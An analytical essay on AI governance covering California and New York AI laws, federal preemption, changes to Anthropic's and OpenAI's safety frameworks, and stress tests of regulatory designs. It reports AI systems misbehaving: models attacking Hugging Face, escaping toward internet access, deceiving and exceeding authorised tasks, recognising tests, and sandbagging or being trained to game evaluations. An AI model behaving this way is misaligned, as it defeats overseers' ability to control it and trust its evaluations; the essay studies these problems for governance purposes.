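When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it singled out the largest models, whatever their use, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed, because it uses the same computation threshold and most of its duties apply only to large companies. The two decisions can still be consistent, since a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light. But in that case, his real objection was probably to how heavy SB 1047's duties were.

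Learning explains part of the change. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 contains all three. The report also stressed outside checks, and a July draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement in September. According to City & State New York (2025), SB 53 became law after "significant changes at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers".

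Lawmakers might have dropped the audits because there were too few qualified auditors, although the audits would not have started for five years, which left time to train more. The companies' letters and the legislature's working drafts would show who asked for the deletion and what reasons they gave.

SB 53 did not erode an existing rule, because SB 1047 never became law and California had no comparable one. SB 53 protects the public less than SB 1047 would have, but more than another veto would have, so whether it was a victory for the industry depends on what would have happened otherwise.

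### New York's rewrite

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if lawmakers promise to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its entire text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. City & State describes her opening proposal as a nearly verbatim copy of the California law. Legislators at first refused, then won some concessions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

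New York's final law dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts. It kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to write further rules. The deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, and the regulator could still make the law stricter, so an article in the New York Law Journal (2025) undersold the agreed law by arguing that it went no further in substance than California's.

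Hochul complained in her memorandum that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This could justify clearer duties, and a wish to match California could justify identical ones. Neither explains the lower fines very well, because a company can follow one safety framework in both states even if New York punishes violations more heavily.

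Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The RAISE Act comes closer than the other cases to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because companies pressed for changes and the text moved towards what they wanted. But a critic would still have to show that the stronger version was better for the public and that Hochul wouldn't have demanded the same changes without lobbying. She may have had other motives. She signed the bill eight days after President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, and she may have thought a law that matched California's would be easier to defend. The companies' written requests to her office would be the best evidence, especially if they asked for lower fines.

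### Overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back in their race with China. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. This margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the day before and Cruz voted for removal once the provision was certain to fail. Another attempt, through that year's defence bill, also failed.

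The president then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

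A presidential order can make a state law more expensive to keep, even though it can't repeal it. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the act in August 2025, months before the president's order, because its own politicians and businesses disagreed about it. Legislators' minutes or emails about the cost of defending the act would help to separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the local disagreement.

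As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law overriding state AI rules. The leading bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules that protect people more than the federal ones. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a federal floor, but not under a ceiling, which would rule out stricter state rules. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the prospects for a floor.

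In the meantime the federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed a set covering controls and audits for the most advanced models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

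The federal campaign fits several explanations. AI companies and investors lobbied for a single national rule, and many also opposed strict national rules. The administration has its own reasons to want fast growth and a lead over China. A company's response to a strict federal bill is a fairly good test of whether its real concern is the number of different laws or how strict they are. If it objects to the patchwork of state laws, it should accept one strict federal law. A company that opposes New York's law as part of a patchwork, and then opposes the same requirements in a federal bill, mainly wants weaker rules.

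### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can revise their frontier safety frameworks much faster than legislatures can revise laws. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company's safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment.

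The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several smaller changes that came first:

- In October 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far from dangerous, and lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.
- In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below.
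- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. Eight days later it released the first model to which that security standard applied.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it said assessing models every three months had forced staff to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. After reconsidering the insider threat, it also concluded that a few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. Both arguments are plausible, but Anthropic benefited from each change and approved it internally, without needing anyone independent to agree.

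Anthropic's main reason for the much larger change in 2026 was competition. It argues in the policy that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In a statement to Business Insider, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to need a way out of it later, but it admits in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

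The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. The policy also includes a few firmer commitments that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes competitors' actions into account too, but in a different way.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
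|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Delays a "highly capable" model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | No special rule |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Matches or exceeds them, and delays if necessary | No special rule |
| A competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | No automatic duty to delay | May reduce its own safeguards |

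Anthropic's commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one company is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise one. Both of its duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026. Roughly, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's researchers, or if AI help doubles the pace of progress. Since the July revision, AI help that only keeps the pace constant doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without it.

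That is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, and Anthropic says the idea has been hard to define. But METR estimated in October that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that the threshold is no longer remote.

Anthropic also added new safeguards. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which has given METR material to check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public's interest in the company, can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information experts would consider important. These measures make Anthropic's reasoning easier to criticise but don't replace a rule that could stop a model.

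Critics and defenders disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied to the post on LessWrong, an online forum, that employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

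This is rule erosion rather than regulatory capture, because no regulator was involved. Competition and convenience are hard to separate as motives, since keeping a promise is most inconvenient when rivals are close. Anthropic's internal forecasts from late 2025 would help test its account. If they showed that the old policy was about to block a particular model, the timing would make the change look much less like a result of learning. If they showed that the next few models would have passed anyway, Anthropic's account would be more convincing.

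### OpenAI's list of dangers

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version removed persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also said its usage rules would cover political manipulation.

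European law partly restored the protection that OpenAI had dropped. Harmful manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks in the EU's code of practice. According to iXBT, a Russian technology site, it is also in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for meeting legal duties.

Keeping legal duties and voluntary commitments in separate documents may help a company avoid legal risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties such as those in the AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* can go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. California's SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so a company has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in another document that is easier to revise.

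The same 2025 version introduced OpenAI's clause on competitors. Before reducing its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than a right to match the competition, but the minimum level of safeguards still depends on the least careful company. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI started at 9, a rival's release at 4 could let OpenAI fall to 5, and another rival's release at 2 could then let it fall to 3. The condition on overall risk should prevent most of this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

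### OpenAI tightens its rules

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached the highest danger level, Critical, until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the hacking abilities of its forthcoming Astra model were at this level. It slowed development, "as required by the company's preparedness framework", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

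OpenAI went further after its models attacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. The company also began to monitor far more of what its models do with tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff are then expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

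OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

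By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. The outside assessors embedded in the company now work under rules on conflicts of interest and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

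OpenAI's sincere effort to learn from its failures explains much of this. It changed the parts of its system that had failed, although the changes took computing power and time and its competitor Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI said the changes weren't solely a response to the Hugging Face attack (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

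But OpenAI's own interests made this lesson unusually easy to learn. A model that can break out of its test environment threatens the company's computers and secrets, so OpenAI would want to contain it even if it didn't care about the public. Shelving GPT-6.1 may also have cost less than it seems, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Fear of regulation may also have influenced the decision, because the government had halted the launch of an Anthropic model in June.

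There was also some loosening. In late July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the gravest risks, and divided its work among other teams, iXBT reports, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it announced the rewrite 11 days after warning that Astra might already be at that level. In the meantime, some work on Astra continued under new controls that OpenAI itself judged good enough.

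On 30 November OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, partly so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. This suggests that OpenAI doubts it can stay cautious for long if its rivals don't. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause for the same reason. Shared limits could also suit a company that has already paid for expensive safeguards and wants its rivals to pay for them too.

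OpenAI's internal estimates of what each pause cost, and of how GPT-6.1 would have sold, would show how much the company gave up. Outsiders will find its later conduct easier to judge. If OpenAI keeps its new reviews after a rival has overtaken it, or supports a law requiring them, the reviews will be much harder to dismiss as a reaction to one embarrassing summer.

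## Testing governance designs against these pressures

Most of the weaknesses in the previous cases appeared only after a rule was in force or a company had made a promise. A governance stress test is meant to find them earlier. Testers play someone who would gain if a rule or institution failed, work out the easiest way for that person to make it fail, and record who would notice and how soon. Security engineers have long attacked their own computer systems in this way, but many of the most damaging moves against a law are legal.

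### Obeying the letter of the AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways companies could lighten their duties under the EU AI Act through avoision, which means obeying a law's wording while defeating its purpose. Companies have a financial motive to do this. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover give companies a reason to stay within the Act's wording.

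The list includes only moves that follow the law's wording but work against its intent, and that make economic sense for the company. Yew and colleagues sort them into three tiers by how much of the Act the company escapes.

In the first tier, scope, the company avoids the Act entirely. The Act covers "machine-based" systems that have some autonomy, so the company might add a token human reviewer, who approves whatever the software recommends, and argue that a person made the decision. People tend to rely too heavily on such recommendations, so the reviewer would do little to reduce the risk. The company could also pass the AI's output through a simple program that follows human-written rules, since the Act excludes such programs. Or it could employ the reviewer outside the EU and send only the reviewer's decisions to Europe.

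Using a token reviewer is riskier than it looks. The Act's definition of an AI system explicitly includes software that produces recommendations, and according to one of its explanatory passages, the Act should also cover foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU. The company would be relying on a court to read both passages narrowly.

The second tier uses the Act's exemptions. One covers models developed solely for scientific research, and it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could do its early work under this exemption, publish nothing, and ignore it when the resulting data or models end up in products. Another exemption frees open-source systems from some or all duties, but the Act doesn't precisely define a free and open-source licence. A company could claim this exemption for a model that needs hardware hardly anyone else owns, or that lacks the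 safety filters other businesses would need to use it lawfully. However, the open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, and general-purpose models with systemic risk don't get the relief available to other open-source general-purpose models.

In the third tier, categories, the company stays under the Act but moves into a class with lighter duties. Software for schools is often high-risk, so a company might market it as a general-purpose model that happens to suit schools. A business that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the original developer's duties. To avoid those duties, it might change the system's behaviour with written instructions instead of further training, even if the result is the same. To avoid the systemic-risk class, a developer could use a large model to train a smaller one that falls below the computation threshold, or spread training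 over so many devices that nobody can measure the total. It could also report only the tests on which its model looks weak, but this has a commercial drawback because customers and investors want high scores.

The "sandbagging" example doesn't seem to meet the paper's own conditions. In sandbagging, a developer trains a model to do badly on a test unless the user enters a password. Yew and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's emissions software, but that software was illegal. A developer that secretly disabled its model during an official evaluation would probably be breaking the law too.

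Most of the moves are hypotheses, because the Act was too new in 2025 to have produced many cases. Yew and colleagues rely mainly on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules didn't cover. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a small vehicle in 2001 so that American environmental rules would treat it as a light truck. These precedents make it likely that some companies will exploit the AI Act's definitions, but they don't show which ones. Courts may close some of the gaps. Yew and colleagues also accept that loopholes occasionally lead to useful inventions.

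Yew and colleagues recommend stating clearly that a system with a human or software layer on top is still an AI system, using technical standards to define open-source release, and having independent assessors judge a system's risk. Standards committees in which industry is already well represented would carry out some of these recommendations. The analysis leaves out lobbying and standard-setting, so a full stress test would also have to look for weaknesses in the recommendations themselves.

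### War games

Researchers have used role-playing games to study how other people would respond to a move, which a list of moves doesn't show. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies that are racing to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, and it can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, sometimes by rolling dice.

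*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Only a few games produced a treaty to slow down or share the development of the most powerful AI. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Players seldom prioritized audits. Strong early safety measures sometimes gave way to other goals in later turns. Company teams told governments that safety was vital, then cut corners near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most powerful system a chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

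Some of these patterns come from the game's rules. Its designers made AI advance faster than they expected in reality and had companies outpace governments that didn't act early, so it isn't surprising that governments fell behind. A team that delayed at the end also risked losing, while going ahead caused no real harm. Real companies face different incentives. For example, OpenAI shelved a model in 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, although that model was far less powerful than those at the end of the game.

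The evidence also comes from a narrow group. The three facilitators helped to design the game and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people working or training in AI or its governance. The analysis leaves out games with a "policy tree", a later feature based on research into AI regulation, so it can't show whether better policy options would have changed the results. The games are poor evidence of how often real governments would break a treaty, but more useful for showing that negotiators need to decide how they would detect secret research before anyone signs.

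A newer method tests the rules themselves, whereas ordinary crisis exercises test who responds and how quickly. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) announces a July session at the WSIS Forum, a United Nations conference on digital policy, where Bath Spa University and Auracelle AI Governance Labs presented the method. Players from government, industry, the military, universities and civil society, who can take part at different times, test whether a particular treaty clause or regulation survives hostile moves, a split among allies and sudden shocks. The announcement reports no results, and its claim that no equivalent method exists is too strong, since Intelligence Rising already subjected agreements to secret cheating. To show that the method works, its makers would need to predict where a real rule will fail and then check whether it does.

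### A treaty on paper

Another way to test a treaty, without players, is to ask how officials in one country would carry it out. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a treaty called *A Narrow Path*, which would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years. Independent national regulators would license smaller models and could stop training runs or dissolve companies. A red-teaming exercise examined how this would work in China and found four weak points.

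China's regulator would struggle to stay independent of a ruling party that controls the rest of the state. Local governments are another problem because their leaders benefit from successful companies. When China tightened its air pollution rules in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A developer could also get around the treaty's computation limit by training several models below it and merging them. China would have less reason to comply once it could make its own advanced chips and no longer needed foreign ones.

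The exercise suggested copying China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators are not independent but international inspectors can check their work. It also suggested giving the central government and the Communist Party a larger role, to prevent local officials from protecting their favourite companies. This could solve the local problem, but if Beijing decided to break the treaty, the same chain of command would help it do so everywhere at once.

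Like the list of AI Act loopholes, this was a desk exercise based on precedents, with nobody playing the Chinese officials. Inspecting a reactor is also easier than inspecting software that someone can copy. The United States might have just as strong a motive to leave the treaty, so a fair test would attack the design from the American side too.

### Private regulators that compete

A government that lacks expertise could license private companies to regulate on its behalf. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, while the licence would guarantee their quality. For biological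 weapons, a group of experts would license only testing companies whose work gave high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists build them.

Private regulators could attract engineers and investment that a public agency can't. The government would also have less to oversee, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate, but the proposal addresses a real problem.

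Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk that companies will choose the regulator that finds the fewest problems. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak American oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. They say the government must measure results and withdraw licences from lax regulators. This could work for car accidents, which happen every day, but not for rare catastrophes, because several years without one would be weak evidence of safety, as they were for the space shuttle before Challenger. Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. A regulator with so few possible clients would depend heavily on each of them.

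Much depends on how the government pays the regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two payment methods in a game-theory model. A regulator can use good tests, which cost 1 unit per company and catch 60% of unsafe companies, or cheap tests, which catch none. AI companies see which tests the regulator uses before they decide whether to be careful.

The first method pays the regulator a bounty for every unsafe company it catches. If good tests deter companies from unsafe behavior, the regulator earns no bounties and loses 1. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tests, and companies become careless again.

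The second method, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays every regulator in advance and takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator with good tests keeps 0.2 after costs when companies behave safely. A regulator with cheap tests attracts unsafe behaviour, misses it and loses the whole payment.

This assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share q, a regulator with cheap tests can expect to keep 1.2 × (1 − q), and good tests are more profitable only if q is above 83%. A government that can discover most misses may already have much of the expertise it hoped to buy. Raising the payment to 4 would lower the threshold to 25%, but Bova and colleagues find that generous payments also encourage strict regulation of products that carry little risk.

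The model also matches companies with regulators, so it can't test the objection that companies would shop around for a lax one. A government could prevent this by assigning regulators itself, but that would remove much of the competition that was supposed to make regulators inventive.

### Defences and their weak points

The table compares eight defences that a government could combine.

| Defence | Main threat it answers | How it could fail |
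|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns and pays evaluators | Regulatory capture, evidence manipulation | Whoever controls the list of evaluators can slant the results |
| Independent funding and in-house experts | Information capture | Legislators cut the budget, or the experts leave for industry |
| Whistleblower protection | Evidence manipulation | The company tells fewer people what it is doing |
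| Disclosure duties | Evidence manipulation | Important facts disappear among trivial ones |
| Output floors | Metric gaming | The official formula misses a new danger |
| Expiry dates, with new evidence needed for renewal | Rule erosion | Opponents let a good rule expire |
| Rights exempt from balancing | Rights rationalisation | Officials narrow the definition of the right |
| Overlapping overseers | Failure of any single overseer | The overseers share a blind spot |

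Assigning and paying auditors centrally has the best evidence, because a package that included both cut false passes by about 80% in the Gujarat experiment. No comparable experiment has tested the other seven designs in AI, so the case for them rests on reasoning and experience in other industries.

Whistleblower protection matters most when a company hides something that several employees know. Suppose ten people know about a concealed test result, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 40%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 15%, the overall chance rises to 80%. But if the company responds by telling only two people, the overall chance falls to 28%. The law should therefore require companies to keep records that an inspector can demand, so that detection doesn't depend entirely on an employee coming forward.

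Disclosure works best for systems that outsiders could understand if they were allowed to see them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its method is a trade secret, but any competent statistician could assess it if the company published it. The most advanced models, however, can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, and even full access to a model doesn't solve this problem. Rost rated six systems of oversight without a second rater, and warns that oversight of the most advanced AI may look weak because much of it is voluntary, not because the models are hard to understand.

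Output floors come from banking, where some large banks chose assumptions that made their risks look smaller in the models that help determine how much capital they must hold. Under the latest Basel standards, an international agreement on bank regulation, a bank can't use its own models to reduce its total risk figure below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests a similar floor for AI. An AI company would estimate a model's potential for harm by multiplying its training computation by two ratings between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for how widely it can affect other systems and users. Suppose the company chooses ratings of 0.4 and 0.5, for a product of 0.20, while an official table gives 0.8 and 0.9, for a product of 0.72. A floor set at 72.5% of the official figure would raise the company's figure to 0.52, and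 the company would also have to publish both results. The floor limits how much the company can gain from flattering assumptions, but it doesn't help if the official table underrates a new kind of danger, because the company's low figure would then pass. Mehta has not tested the idea, and concedes that such ratios could give false assurance, since a model's abilities can't be audited like a balance sheet.

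Expiry dates can protect the public or endanger it, depending on what expires. Mehta recommends them for the overseer's own powers, so that a later government can't simply inherit a system of surveillance. They are also useful for exemptions and emergency measures. But if a testing rule expires every three years, its opponents can end it by delaying the renewal vote instead of having to repeal it. It is usually safer to put the expiry date on an exception to the rule, so that the original rule returns automatically.

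Some rights are better protected by an absolute rule than weighed against other interests. International law, for instance, bans torture even in wartime. Officials can't get around an absolute rule by inflating the benefits of breaking it, but this encourages them to argue that the rule doesn't cover what they are doing. A government that can't lawfully practise "social scoring" may call its system a fraud check. An absolute rule also leaves no room for the rare case in which breaking it would be justified, so it suits rights whose violation is almost never necessary.

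Overlapping overseers help only if they make different mistakes. If two evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous models independently, only 4% of those models get past both. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 11% do. American courts use several competing tools to predict reoffending, and each state chooses its own. Rost points out that one bad tool therefore can't skew decisions across the whole country, but also that nobody monitors errors across the states.

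### A stress test of a licensing body

Suppose a country requires a licence for each powerful new AI model. The developer chooses an evaluator from an approved list, pays it and forwards its report to the licensing body, which employs a dozen lawyers and no engineers. The evaluator tries 200 times to get the model to help with serious crimes, and the model passes if at most 1% of the attempts succeed. An update needs no new test if the developer reports a success rate no more than 0.3 percentage points above the previous version's. Police need a warrant to read people's conversations with the model. The figures are invented.

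The testers begin by listing who would gain from each failure:

- **Regulatory capture:** the developer, which gets easier rules, and officials who hope to work for it.
- **Evidence manipulation:** the developer, and an evaluator that wants another contract.
- **Rule erosion:** the developer, which can release updates sooner, and a minister who wants credit for new AI services.
- **Rights rationalisation:** the police, who want to search without a warrant, and a developer that would rather hand over conversations than pay for more safety tests.

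They then choose one move for each threat. To capture the body, the developer lends it two engineers free of charge to write its testing guide. The guide allows evaluators to reuse the developer's results instead of making new attempts.

To manipulate the evidence, the developer hires five evaluators and forwards only the best report. If attacks on the model really succeed 2% of the time, the model has a 24% chance of passing a single test by luck and a 74% chance of passing at least one of five.

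The developer erodes the rule by releasing five updates, each 0.3 points worse than the last. The success rate rises from 0.8% to 2.3% without a new test.

The fourth move follows a murder planned with a chatbot's help. The interior ministry asks parliament to let police search everyone's conversations without a warrant, and says powerful models can't be released safely otherwise. The ministry doesn't compare warrantless searches with better safety tests or faster warrants.

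| Move | What would detect it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lent engineers write the guide | The state auditor's regular review | Up to three years |
| Best of five reports | A complaint from one of the other evaluators, or harm after release | Months, if ever |
| Five small updates | A full test when the licence comes up for renewal | Up to two years |
| Searches without a warrant | Everyone can see the proposal, but only a court can stop it | About two years |

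The country revises the design so that the licensing body picks evaluators by lottery, pays them from a levy on developers and receives their reports directly. Evaluators register each test before it starts and make 2,000 attempts. The body hires four engineers, who write the guide and repeat a randomly chosen one in five tests within 30 days, using new questions. Developers must compare every update with the version that the body originally licensed. No new limit on users' rights can take effect until it passes the proportionality test before a judge.

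In the second run, the testers know about these changes and look for ways around them. The developer can no longer collect five reports, and a model with a true rate of 2% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing the longer test. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse the standard questions without making it safer in general. The body's engineers would probably expose this with their new questions, but they repeat only a fifth of tests. If the developer does this with five models, the engineers have a 67% chance of catching it at least once.

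Small updates can no longer add up to more than 0.3 points, so the developer has to ask openly for a higher limit, and opponents would hear about it the same day. The police find a better way around the new rules. They persuade developers to share conversations voluntarily, under a new clause in the terms of service. This is avoision by a public authority. No law has changed, so no judge reviews the arrangement, and a privacy regulator might take several weeks to notice the clause.

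The lottery makes evaluators less dependent on developers but more dependent on the head of the licensing body, who now decides which evaluators may enter it. Under the old design, a developer could choose a lenient evaluator for itself, but it couldn't stop anyone else from hiring a strict one. Now a minister who wants the country's leading developer to get its licence asks the head to remove the two strictest evaluators, and the head does so for "administrative reasons". The body doesn't publish its reasons, so the first person likely to notice is again the state auditor, up to three years later.

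In a third version, a panel that the minister doesn't appoint controls the list. It publishes a reason whenever it removes an evaluator, and the evaluator can appeal within two weeks. The state auditor can also order one extra test a year from an evaluator of its choice. The requirement for a judge's approval now covers conversations that companies share voluntarily. An improper removal would be discovered in days instead of years. But a corrupt evaluator could use the appeal to keep working, so the panel also needs the power to suspend it for a few weeks. A minister might try to misuse that power too.

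An exercise on paper can find only the moves its participants imagine, and its detection times are guesses. A real licensing body should hire people who know the industry's methods, such as former lobbyists and evaluators, and pay them for each weakness they find. It should also write down how quickly it expects to detect each move, plant a few harmless fake violations in its first year, and compare the actual detection times with its predictions.
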